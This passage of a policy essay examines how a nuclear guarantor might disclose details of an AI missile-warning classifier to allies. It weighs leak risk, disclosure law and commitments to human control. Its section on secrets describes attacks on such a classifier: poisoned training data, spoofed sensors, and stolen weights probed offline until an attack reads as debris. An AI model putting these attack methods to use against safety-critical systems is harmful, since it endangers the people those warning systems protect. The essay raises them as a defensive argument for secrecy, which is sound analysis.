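A sceptic can make a good case that hidden algorithms and data have little effect on an ally's confidence. Allies have lived with secrecy about nuclear command for seventy years, and most of them have stayed without nuclear weapons. They judge the guarantor by what they can see, including its troops, aircraft, elections and president's remarks. Doubts about a classifier matter little compared with doubts about whether a president would risk an American city for an ally. Suppose an ally puts the president's willingness to act anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent, and the technical reliability of the system between 97 and 100 per cent. The estimated probability of a response then runs from 29 to 90 per cent. If the guarantor opened its files and proved the system perfect, the lower end would rise only to 30 per cent, a change too small for the ally's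 cabinet to notice.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, similarly says that assurance depends on allies expecting the United States to have both the capability and the will to extend deterrence and to defend them if it fails (NIPP, 2025). It argues that political polarisation in the United States appears to weaken allies' belief in that will. Algorithms would fall under capability in this account, which the institute does not see as the problem.

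*Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) measured how much American polarisation affects confidence in the US nuclear guarantee. In August 2024 the researchers surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain. Each respondent read a short description of an imaginary American government in 2028. The researchers randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress (and therefore whether government was divided), and whether the public was highly polarised. Among other questions, they asked whether the American promise to protect the respondent's country against nuclear threats was reliable. They asked Americans about the guarantees to allies instead.

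A highly polarised public lowered the perceived reliability of the guarantee by 5.3 percentage points. A very partisan president and divided government each lowered it by 4.0 points. The president's party made no detectable difference. High polarisation lowered general favourability towards the government much more, by 17.6 points. A smaller repeat in June 2025, with 1,590 Americans and Britons, gave broadly similar results.

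These findings support the sceptic's claim that politics shapes confidence in a nuclear guarantee, but they are somewhat less precise than they look. The main estimates pool all five countries, including the United States and India, which has no American nuclear guarantee. The researchers also calculated their margins of error by grouping respondents by country, a method that tends to understate uncertainty when there are only five groups. Many respondents explained their answers by citing gridlock and infighting, but they had just read in the survey how polarised the public was and whether government was divided, which may have prompted these explanations.

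Webley-Brown and Sukin did not vary anything about technology, so their experiment cannot show that technology matters less than politics. Their 5 points are also not comparable with the 12 points in Schwartz and Horowitz's first sample, because the two teams asked different questions on different scales about different countries.

Other evidence also favours the sceptic on the response estimate. *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis* found in a survey experiment that conventional and nuclear signals, and diplomatic statements of support, made South Koreans feel safer from North Korean aggression. None of those signals involves an algorithm. The experiment measured something different from Sukin's, so both results can hold despite their apparent conflict. A South Korean could feel safer from the North because American bombers had arrived, and still want a national arsenal as a check on American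 decisions.

The sceptic's account is much weaker on the mistake estimate. Defining assurance as capability plus will leaves out the fear that the guarantor will act when it should not, and Sukin's work suggests this fear is common. Webley-Brown and Sukin found that people who expected the imaginary government to follow a moderate foreign policy viewed it more favourably, by 8.6 points, while those who expected a hawkish policy viewed it less favourably, by 7.3. These are correlations, but they fit the researchers' broader reading that foreign publics value scrutiny as well as speed. Another study, of 27,250 people in 24 countries, found that American restraint over the war in Ukraine reassured allies and partners more than displays of force did, according to a summary on the Peace Research Center Prague's *Lauren Sukin* page.

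A sceptic can fairly reply that people judge restraint, too, by looking at the president. South Koreans became anxious in 2017 because of Donald Trump's "fire and fury" rhetoric, not because of software. Most citizens will never hear of a warning classifier, so politics probably determines both estimates for them.

It does not settle them for the ally's officials. A duty officer in the ally's defence ministry has to know how often to expect a false alarm, whoever is in the White House. Political distrust and secrecy may also reinforce each other. An ally that trusts the guarantor's leaders may assume that a hidden error rate is probably low, but one that has stopped trusting them has no reason to, and the same secrecy will look worse to it. If so, hidden algorithms would do most damage when political confidence is already falling, which is how Creedon describes the present mood. Nobody discussed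 here has tested this inference.

### Finding out which estimate is the problem

The two estimates call for different remedies, so an official should find out which one troubles a particular ally before deciding what to disclose. In the 2023 survey results, Japanese respondents doubted that the United States would act, and a briefing on safeguards against false alarms would not address that doubt. Australians were more confident that it would act than keen for it to, so safeguards are more relevant to them. South Korea needs attention to both, since Sukin finds that one group there fears abandonment and another fears unwanted nuclear use, and each may see a national arsenal as the solution. All of these surveys are at least three years old and record citizens' views, so an official should check them against what the ally's defence staff say now.

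It also helps to ask the ally what it would do differently if it knew the hidden fact. In the classifier example, the ally could do without a round-the-clock staff if the false-alarm rate were 0.01 per cent, but at 1 per cent it would hire one and insist on a direct line to the guarantor's warning centre. If the ally's officials cannot name anything that would change, they are probably worried about the guarantor's politics, and technical disclosure will do little to reassure them. If they ask first about their own radar, they may care less about the error rate than about who is held responsible for an alarm that started with their data.

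## Choosing what to tell allies and what to keep secret

Once an ally has said which secret fact would change its behaviour, the guarantor's officials have to decide whether to reveal it and to whom. They can tell the public, and therefore adversaries; a standing forum where many allied governments consult, such as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group; a few cleared technical staff from one ally, such as radar engineers and warning officers; or no one.

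Officials will decide badly what to disclose if they treat "the AI" as a single secret. Some facts about a system are useful to allies and harmless to disclose, while others would let an attacker defeat it. Both kinds exist for the hypothetical warning classifier, which gets some of its data from the ally's own radar.

### What each fact gives an ally and an adversary

The classifier's existence and function are the safest facts to disclose. An ally that knows what the software does, and that it neither recommends targets nor transmits orders, can stop worrying about the worst possibilities. An adversary would gain little, since it would already assume that a modern warning centre uses such software, and the Defense Innovation Unit advertised for something similar in a public tender. Making these facts public may even reassure adversaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial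 Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with 30 specialists, records a concern that states may assume the worst about a rival's use of AI and believe that the rival's early-warning systems can launch weapons automatically.

Where in the process a person decides is the detail most relevant to allies' fear of entrapment. The guarantor might say that a duty officer checks every alert against a different kind of sensor before passing it up the chain of command. The ally then knows where a false alarm can be stopped. An adversary also learns that it could deceive or overload the officer, and that blinding the other sensor would help. But to exploit this, it would need details such as how many minutes the officer has, which the guarantor can withhold.

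Overall test results let an ally plan. If the guarantor reports 3,000 harmless test events without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, and the ally can plan for at most about one false alarm a year instead of ten, provided the test events resemble real ones. This figure would help an adversary little, because it doesn't reveal what kind of event fools the classifier. The miss rate is more sensitive, because an attacker who knew that the classifier missed one attack in five might think it had a good chance of achieving surprise. The guarantor loses little by withholding the miss rate, since missed warnings barely change the chance of retaliation as long as the guarantor's forces survive.

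*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a tabletop exercise in which policy and technical specialists advised a fictional leader during a nuclear crisis. The players complained that they lacked accuracy statistics and could not see how the military had tested its systems. They also wanted to know where the data came from and how to tell expected from unexpected behaviour. But they worried that sharing too much about test procedures would help adversaries improve their own systems. Because the players were advising their own government, the exercise shows what a careful official would ask but is only indirect evidence of what would reassure an ally.

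Describing the kinds of errors the classifier makes is more useful to an ally than giving its average error rate, but it is also more useful to an attacker. Suppose the classifier tends to mistake space launches for missiles when only one satellite can see them. If the ally knew this, its duty officer would know which alerts to query. An adversary with the same information could disguise an attack as a space launch, or stage space launches to cause false alarms.

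In November 1979 NORAD mistakenly reported a Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, and radar sites reported no missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. An ally told that exercise data could enter the live system, and that the radars would contradict it, would have known what to ask the next time, while one told only of "a technical fault" would have learned nothing it could use.

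An ally that knows the sources of the training data can judge whether the classifier was trained on launches like those it would face, and whether its own radar's tracks are among the examples. An adversary with the same information would know what to corrupt. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists poisoned training data among the main ways to attack military AI, along with stealing model weights, blinding or spoofing sensors and disabling data relays. An adversary whose own test launches supply the examples could mislead the classifier without breaking in, by flying its tests on one kind of path and saving another for war. It could also train a copy of the classifier on similar data and rehearse against that.

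"Threshold" can mean the classifier's alarm threshold, which the guarantor can change quickly, or a sensor's limit, meaning the faintest heat or smallest radar echo it reports. The hardware fixes this limit for years. An adversary who knows either one can work out how dim, small or low-flying an attack must be to escape notice. The ally has good reason to ask about the alarm threshold but much less use for the limits of the guarantor's sensors.

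An ally would learn almost nothing from the model weights, since even the guarantor's engineers cannot work out from them why the classifier makes a given decision. An adversary that obtained the weights could run the classifier on its own computers, where the guarantor would not see the tests. It could alter a simulated missile track slightly, keep the changes that lowered the score, and repeat until the classifier labelled an attack as debris.

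### When showing a hidden capability pays

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) examine what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary learns of them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may fail once the enemy knows about it and can repair the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability.

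If a government says nothing about such a capability, it deters no one and reassures no one. If it claims to have the capability without proof, it may not be believed, and if it offers proof, the adversary may learn how to respond. Green and Long propose that officials ask how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. At one extreme they put CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s meant to interfere with Soviet command systems. It was valuable in war and the Soviets could have patched the weakness fairly easily, so concealment was the obvious choice. At the other extreme, the United States revealed its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was hardly unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

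In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) develop this into a general argument about long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Applied to the classifier, the argument favours revealing facts about parts of the system that the guarantor could replace if the facts leaked. The guarantor can reset an alarm threshold in an afternoon and retrain a model in weeks or months, but replacing a satellite's sensor takes years.

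Green and Long also describe a middle course, in which a state shows what a capability can do but misleads the adversary about how it works. They think the United States probably did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, and they cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly suggests revealing what the armed forces can do, but withholding the crucial technical data rather than falsifying it. This suits allies better, because a guarantor that feeds false details to an adversary can hardly keep them from its allies, who might plan their own defences around them.

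### When transparency endangers the state that grants it

Green and Long write about a state that wants to be seen. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, write about one that must let others look. They ask why rivals keep arming when an agreement to stop would save both of them money, and they answer with a model of two states. One might arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects secret arming. Two conditions have to hold:

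- The transparency requirement: τ must be at least some minimum, τ_min, or the first state will be tempted to cheat.
- The security requirement: τ must be no more than some maximum, τ_max, because beyond that point the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to exploit the knowledge by attacking or building up its own arms.

A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring it needs, τ_min, is no greater than the maximum, τ_max. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, there would be no maximum, and some level of monitoring would always support a deal. In practice, inspectors also see other things.

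Coe and Vaynman trace this trade-off through several historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but because of its obstruction the outside world never became sure that they had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars covered only the building of large warships, which governments could count through espionage without inspections.

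Their most useful idea for a disclosure official is that secrets can be "colocated", so that showing one exposes another. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning it into weapons could mean visiting many military bases, where they would see a great deal else. Disclosing details of a warning classifier can expose many other secrets, because a list of its training data also reveals the guarantor's sensors and, with a little work, the gaps between them.

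Coe and Vaynman also warn that voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences. Suppose the guarantor tells a consultation body how many false alarms occurred each month. An adversary that launched a decoy in March and obtained a report showing one false alarm that month could infer that the decoy probably worked. If the guarantor instead reported "fewer than three" for the whole year, the ally would learn nearly as much and the adversary much less.

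### How far these arguments apply to allies

Both pairs of researchers test their arguments on rivals, and nobody has measured how well those arguments describe disclosure to an ally. The trade-off should certainly be milder with an ally. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that the monitoring state may use what it learns to attack. An ally that relies on the guarantor for its survival has no wish to blind the guarantor's warning system. The danger is instead that an adversary obtains the information through the ally, through spying, hacking or an official's carelessness. The upper limit on transparency therefore depends mainly on the chance of a leak and the harm it would do, and much less on the ally's intentions.

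An ally's intentions still matter a little, because revealing a capability can also spread the technology. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) examines this danger. An ally considering its own nuclear arsenal would also need early warning, and detailed knowledge of the guarantor's classifier might give it a useful start. The guarantor also cannot take back what it has shared if the ally's government changes.

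The lower limit also changes, because an ally wants to narrow its estimates of how likely the guarantor is to respond and to make a mistake, rather than to police a treaty. If it cannot narrow them, it can hedge, for example by withdrawing its radar data or looking for other protection. A moderate amount of information may be enough, as in the classifier example, where the ally needed to know only whether to expect false alarms once a year or every five weeks.

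Green and Long ask when a state should reveal its strengths to impress an audience. Disclosure to allies is harder in one respect, because some allies want to hear about weaknesses. An ally that fears abandonment may want to be impressed, but Sukin's South Korean experiments suggest that an impressive guarantee can increase the fear of unwanted nuclear use. An ally worried about mistakes wants to know how often the system fails, in what circumstances, and who would catch the failure, and an adversary wants the same information. It is safe enough to tell allies at what point a person decides. Describing the system's errors would also ease the fear of entrapment, but the description would be dangerous if it leaked.

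### The case for telling allies very little

Allies have long relied on command systems they cannot see, which is also an argument for keeping the secrets. If a guarantor starts explaining its algorithms, it could weaken allies' confidence. An ally's minister who had never thought about false alarms would learn that even a good classifier may produce about one a year. Once the guarantor has published a rate, allies will take its silence after the next upgrade as bad news.

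*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) gives a recent example of how disclosure can create doubt. Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays who stated the always/never rule) examines a US Strategic Command document on the testing of nuclear weapons and their command and control. He argues that the methods it reveals for estimating reliability may give American commanders false confidence that strikes will go as planned. An ally reading his analysis would have a doubt that it could not have had while the methods were unknown.

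Many recipients would also struggle to use what they learned. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, the technical players questioned whether the fictional systems were realistic, while the policy players could not judge this and tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. If that is typical of allied ministries, a technical annex could worry officials more than it informs them. A guarantor that withholds details can also share them later, but it cannot undo a leak.

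This is a strong case, but the record it relies on is less clear than it looks. Canada shares NORAD with the United States, so one ally had a place in the command that raised the false alarm of 1979. Other allies' trust did not depend on ignorance of every failure either. After false alerts on 3 and 6 June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered an investigation on 20 June, and Hart and Goldwater, in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, asked for an unclassified version to be published. NATO survived the embarrassment, which is weak evidence that candour does no harm, since nobody measured allied confidence at the time. But the episode shows that a government can publish an account of warning errors without giving up its warning system.

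The past may also be a poor guide to the present, because the same secrecy can look worse to allies when political trust is low. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) starts, as its title indicates, from the premise that the guarantee is weakening. The technology has also changed. A guarantor could honestly tell allies that its own people understood a rule-based program, but it would be harder to say that of a deep-learning classifier.

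Secrecy also makes it harder for allies to practise. Holmes points out that armed forces get poor results from equipment they never practise with under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which players without the right clearance hear only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". An ally told only this much cannot rehearse its response to a machine-generated warning. Such practice may become more necessary, because General Cotton said in 2024, according to a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, that advanced AI could speed up data-sharing with allies. US doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, requires "unambiguous, reliable, accurate" warning of attacks on allies as well as on the United States, so an ally has good grounds to ask how well a new classifier meets that standard.

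There is good reason to keep model weights and sensor limits secret, since they would help an attacker a great deal and an ally little, but no good reason to hide from allies that the system exists, what it does, or at what point a person decides. Test results, errors and data are harder to decide about, and the main consideration is how many people would see them.

### Why the size of the audience matters

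Suppose each government that receives a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it to an adversary. If the United States shares a secret with all 31 of its NATO allies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27 per cent.

The 1 per cent is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent and that all governments are equally careful, but an adversary will look for the least careful one. If that government's risk is 10 per cent and the other 30 stay at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 33 per cent. The risk grows even more over time. If the 1 per cent applies to each year, one recipient has a 10 per cent chance of leaking the secret within ten years, and the group of 31 has a 96 per cent chance. A guarantor should therefore assume that anything it tells a large group will eventually reach its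 adversaries, and prefer to tell that group things that go out of date quickly.

### Scoring the classifier

An official can combine these considerations in a table. The scores below are invented for the classifier example. The value score, from 0 to 10, measures how much knowing the fact would change what the radar-owning ally does. The harm score, from 0 to 1,000, measures how much an adversary could do with the leaked fact and how long the guarantor would need to repair the damage. These two factors are close to Green and Long's two questions. The harm scale is longer because leaked weights could be hundreds of times more damaging than the news that a classifier exists. A point of harm counts the same as a point of value.

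Expected harm is the harm score multiplied by the chance of a leak. If the audience is the public, that chance is 100 per cent, so expected harm equals the harm score. The rule is to choose the widest audience for which the value to the ally exceeds the expected harm.

| Fact | Value to ally | Harm if leaked | Expected harm: 31 governments (27%) | Expected harm: one ally's staff (1%) | Widest audience |
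|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | Public |
| Its function | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Public |
| Where a person decides | 8 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.04 | Public |
| Overall test results | 8 | 20 | 5.4 | 0.2 | Consultation body |
| Kinds of error | 8 | 100 | 27 | 1 | Cleared technical staff |
| Sources of training data | 5 | 60 | 16 | 0.6 | Cleared technical staff |
| Alarm threshold | 5 | 100 | 27 | 1 | Cleared technical staff |
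| Sensor limits | 2 | 500 | 134 | 5 | No one |
| Model weights | 1 | 1,000 | 268 | 10 | No one |

The rule is cautious, because it sets one ally's gain against the leak risk of the whole group and gives no credit for what the other members learn. Its main use is to show which judgements matter. Changing a score by a point or two would not move the weights out of the last row. The decision on test results is much closer. If the risk per government were 2 per cent instead of 1, the chance of a leak from the group would rise to 47 per cent and the expected harm to 9.3, and the results would go to cleared staff only. The number of cleared teams also matters. Telling five allies' staff about the kinds of error gives an expected harm of 4.9, below the value of 8, but telling ten allies' staff raises it to 9.6.

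An item's score can change. Once engineers have corrected an error and confirmed the correction, an adversary can do little with a description of it, so the guarantor can disclose it to the consultation body or even the public. Such a disclosure would be the modern equivalent of the 1980 Senate report. The sensor-limits row has an exception for the ally's own radar, because the ally already knows its limits and should tell the guarantor when they change.

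Some of the information that the United States might share with allies may not exist yet. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in NC3. If that is still so, the United States could have many test results but no agreed way to summarize them. Officials should check whether such metrics exist before giving an ally a summary figure.

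Allied staff with clearance may be unable to tell their ministers what reassured them. The guarantor can agree in advance on a sentence they may repeat, such as "we have seen how this system fails, and our procedures cover those cases". The ministers then have to trust their own engineers, which is easier than trusting a foreign government's. Cryptographic and hardware methods may one day let the guarantor prove a claim about an AI model's weights without handing them over.

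### Who can approve a disclosure

An official needs permission to tell an ally about a classifier, even one that scores well. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.11* lets an official with delegated authority disclose classified military information to a foreign government only if the official represents the part of the department that originated it and its classification is within the official's delegated limit. Only the secretary and deputy secretary hold original authority to grant exceptions, which they exercise through an interagency committee. Disclosing information about a classifier that combines data from several organisations may therefore require several approvals, as well as an ally's consent if that ally's radar tracks would be shown to another ally.

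The tests for disclosure resemble the scoring table. AcqNotes' *Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter*, a guide for defence-acquisition staff, says a disclosure must serve American foreign policy, depend on security assurances from the recipient, go no further than its purpose requires, and bring the United States a benefit at least equal to the value of the information. Atomic information has its own rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5030.14* (2011). An official who wants to discuss a warning classifier should settle early which rules apply to each item, because an offer that the lawyers later withdraw will leave the ally more suspicious.

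Wehsener and colleagues note that French law allows the state to keep documents on nuclear weapons classified indefinitely. A European ally that comes to depend on France as well as the United States may get detailed answers about the American system and almost none about the French one.

### Signs of a bad choice

If the guarantor has told an ally too little, or told it the wrong thing, the ally will keep asking the questions that the disclosure was supposed to settle. An official can check this by writing those questions down beforehand and seeing whether the ally still asks them. In the classifier example, the question was whether to keep staff on duty round the clock. If the ally hears that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent and hires the night shift anyway, it may doubt the figure or be worried about something else. New questions are less worrying, because a ministry that moves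 from "does a person check the alerts?" to "what does that person see on the screen?" has probably believed the first answer.

An adversary that has learned too much will adapt. It may start testing missiles on flight paths that the classifier handles badly, launch decoys that exploit a known error, or jam the one radar on which a region's warnings depend. Such changes alone are weak evidence that the adversary learned a secret, because adversaries improve their forces all the time. Officials should look for a change that began after the disclosure and makes sense only if the adversary knew the disclosed fact. If they find one, the guarantor can retrain the classifier or move the alarm threshold, and tell fewer people the new details. The guarantor should also warn the ally whose radar is involved, because the adversary may be using that knowledge against the ally first.

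## Making public commitments to human control

A guarantor can safely tell the public at what point a person checks a warning or makes a decision. Promising to keep a person there is a commitment to human control, the rule that people make, and can withhold, the decisions that lead to nuclear use. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made such commitments, but only some of the wording would cover a warning classifier.

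### What each government has promised

In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended limits on using AI to decide on nuclear use, and Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government publicly rule it out. He recalls in Schneider's interview that Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and that it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. In the review, the United States promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" matters to allies because it extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and advice that shape it.

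Britain and France adopted versions of the sentence later in 2022. The three governments' joint working paper of that year, discussed in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), changed "a human in the loop" to "human control and involvement". "In the loop" suggests that the process stops until a person acts, whereas someone could be "involved" by watching a process that does not wait. "Control" is a stronger word than "involvement", but the paper does not specify what a person must be able to do to have it. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) found that all five of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states favoured humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

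The joint wording is still current. A French delegate repeated it at the United Nations on 31 October 2025 on behalf of all three governments (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025), so it is a commitment of the Trump administration as well as the Biden administration.

China's promise is narrower than the one the United States made in 2022. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms-control official, says it took the United States a couple of years to get this far. He describes the result as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting, not as an agreement. The sentence covers the decision itself but nothing that informs it. An American official who quotes it to an ally, perhaps because it is better known, is therefore offering less than the United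 States promised in 2022.

Section 1638 of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. It also protects the validation of orders. It covers what happens after the president decides, and does not require anyone to check a warning. Congress passes a new act every year, so officials should check the latest one before citing this provision to an ally.

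| Commitment | Warnings and advice | The leader's decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US, British and French wording, 2022 and 2025 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | Not covered | Left to the president | Covered, as a statement of policy |

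Russia had made no similar statement when Saltini wrote in February 2025, though she reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should remain central.

### What the words leave open

If the guarantor removed the duty officer and let the classifier send its alerts straight to the president's advisers, this would be consistent with the 2024 statement, because the president would still decide. But it would almost certainly break the 2022 promise, since a warning of attack is critical to informing the president.

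Smaller changes are harder to judge. The classifier labels most ambiguous tracks as harmless, and officers may never look at them. Discarding a track is an action "critical to informing" a decision if the track was a missile, but nobody knows that at the time. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve an alert, and always approves it, is only formally in the loop, as is a tired analyst who signs an intelligence summary drafted by a language model.

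All of the executive commitments also cover only the use of nuclear weapons, though an ally might fear several other steps just as much. If an alert automatically led to bombers dispersing or crews moving to higher readiness, that would not break any of the commitments. They also don't cover a conventional strike on missiles that software predicts an adversary is about to launch.

### The vote at the United Nations

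On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This demand is broader than any of the national promises because it covers whole systems, whether or not an action is "critical". The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice and, as far as national security allows, to tell relevant forums how they do it. Like other resolutions of its kind, it is not binding.

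Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States cast the nine votes against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No state that relies on American, British or French protection voted with its guarantor. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), a commentary from a disarmament campaign, criticises nuclear-armed states and "some of their nuclear-supported allies" for opposing the text or abstaining. None of those allies is among the nine, so the ones it criticises must have abstained, as Japan did. China, India and Pakistan also abstained, since *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) finds that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Officials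 should check how an ally voted before they meet its representatives, because a government that voted yes and one that abstained will want different conversations.

The only reason the three Western nuclear powers gave for voting no was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence of their speech, they restated their own commitment to human control. They also defended their guarantees to allies in that speech, rejecting another resolution's description of extended deterrence relationships as "hastening nuclear decision-making".

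Other governments explained their positions on 3 November, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan praised Mexico's efforts and said it had abstained because AI's risks needed to be balanced against its opportunities. India said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that states lacked a common understanding of some concepts in the text and should not stigmatise a whole technology. Among the supporters, Zimbabwe wanted computers never to be able to decide on a launch, and Iran valued the resolution as a step towards transparency about nuclear arsenals. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in an attempt to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which had "elected to turn their back" anyway.

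Switzerland's statement is the most useful for understanding Japan's, because the two governments had a similar reservation but voted differently. Switzerland voted yes, although it thought the text included too little about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and complained that it did not address the particular difficulties of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Japan, which abstained, relies on an American guarantee and Switzerland does not. That probably explains the different votes better than any disagreement about AI, though neither government said so. Japan also offered to go on discussing the subject. A guarantor should treat an abstention of this kind as a request for a better answer. The published policies that the resolution calls for would be one, and the three governments could issue them without having voted for the text.

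Later diplomacy has not settled the wording. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, so it produced no agreed text. The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session, and officials should check for a successor to resolution 80/23 before citing it as the most recent text. At a December 2026 meeting, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 75 states that have renounced such weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and named early-warning systems among their concerns, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, attributes the limits of the UN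 effort to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the year's meetings support that view.

### Why a declaration is cheap

Even a government that intended to cut corners on human control in a crisis would promise to keep people in charge. It would lose nothing by doing so because, as Saltini points out, there is no simple way to verify such a declaration.

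Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little the ally learns. Suppose the ally thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its guarantor is reliable, meaning that it would keep an officer checking the classifier's alerts even in a rushed crisis. Suppose also that 95 per cent of reliable guarantors would make the promise, and 90 per cent of unreliable ones. After hearing it, the ally should put the chance at

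(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.71.

The promise has raised the ally's confidence by one percentage point. If the guarantor had refused to make it, confidence would have fallen to 54 per cent, because so few reliable guarantors would refuse. Withholding a promise that is easy to make therefore lowers confidence more than making it raises confidence. This gives governments a reason to keep repeating the promise, and it gave the three Western powers a reason to restate it when they voted no.

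Now suppose the promise is burdensome enough that 80 per cent of reliable guarantors would make it but only 30 per cent of unreliable ones. The ally's confidence rises to 86 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. The ally's confidence changes because reliable and unreliable guarantors would make the same promise at different rates, and an official can widen that difference in several ways.

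In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) argues that writing human oversight into American law is "essential but insufficient". She supports a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would stop the government from spending congressional funds on fully autonomous nuclear command systems. A spending ban is harder to evade quietly than a statement of policy, because spending leaves records that Congress can examine. Repealing the ban would also take a public vote, which allies would notice. Repealing Section 1638 would take a public vote too, but that section is easier to evade quietly. Even the bill might not protect an ally against a warning classifier that no human checks. Guerra describes the bill both as a mandate for oversight of every process that informs a launch and as a ban on funding full autonomy. The funding ban alone would not cover a system in which software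 issues the warnings and the president decides, because that system is not fully autonomous.

An ally can itself penalize a guarantor that breaks its promise of human control. If the ally owns the radar that feeds the classifier, it can make its data conditional on the promise, so that a guarantor that removed the duty officer would lose the data. This arrangement is more persuasive than a reputation for honesty, which a government might well sacrifice in a nuclear crisis. By contrast, the evidence suggests that threats that tie a leader's hands by automating the response would increase the fear of mistakes.

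The human-control wording about "informing and executing" has outlived a change of president, unlike other American positions on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, arguing that it risked leading to a global regime of centralised control. The Netherlands and South Korea, both under American protection, had proposed the 2025 resolution. The survival of the human-control wording is therefore some evidence that it has support in both parties, which should reassure allies who worry about American polarisation. Repetition by several governments also helps, because if Washington dropped the phrase, London and Paris would have to drop it too or be seen to disagree. But the phrase has hardly changed since 2022, and officials can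 keep repeating it long after new software has altered what it means in practice.

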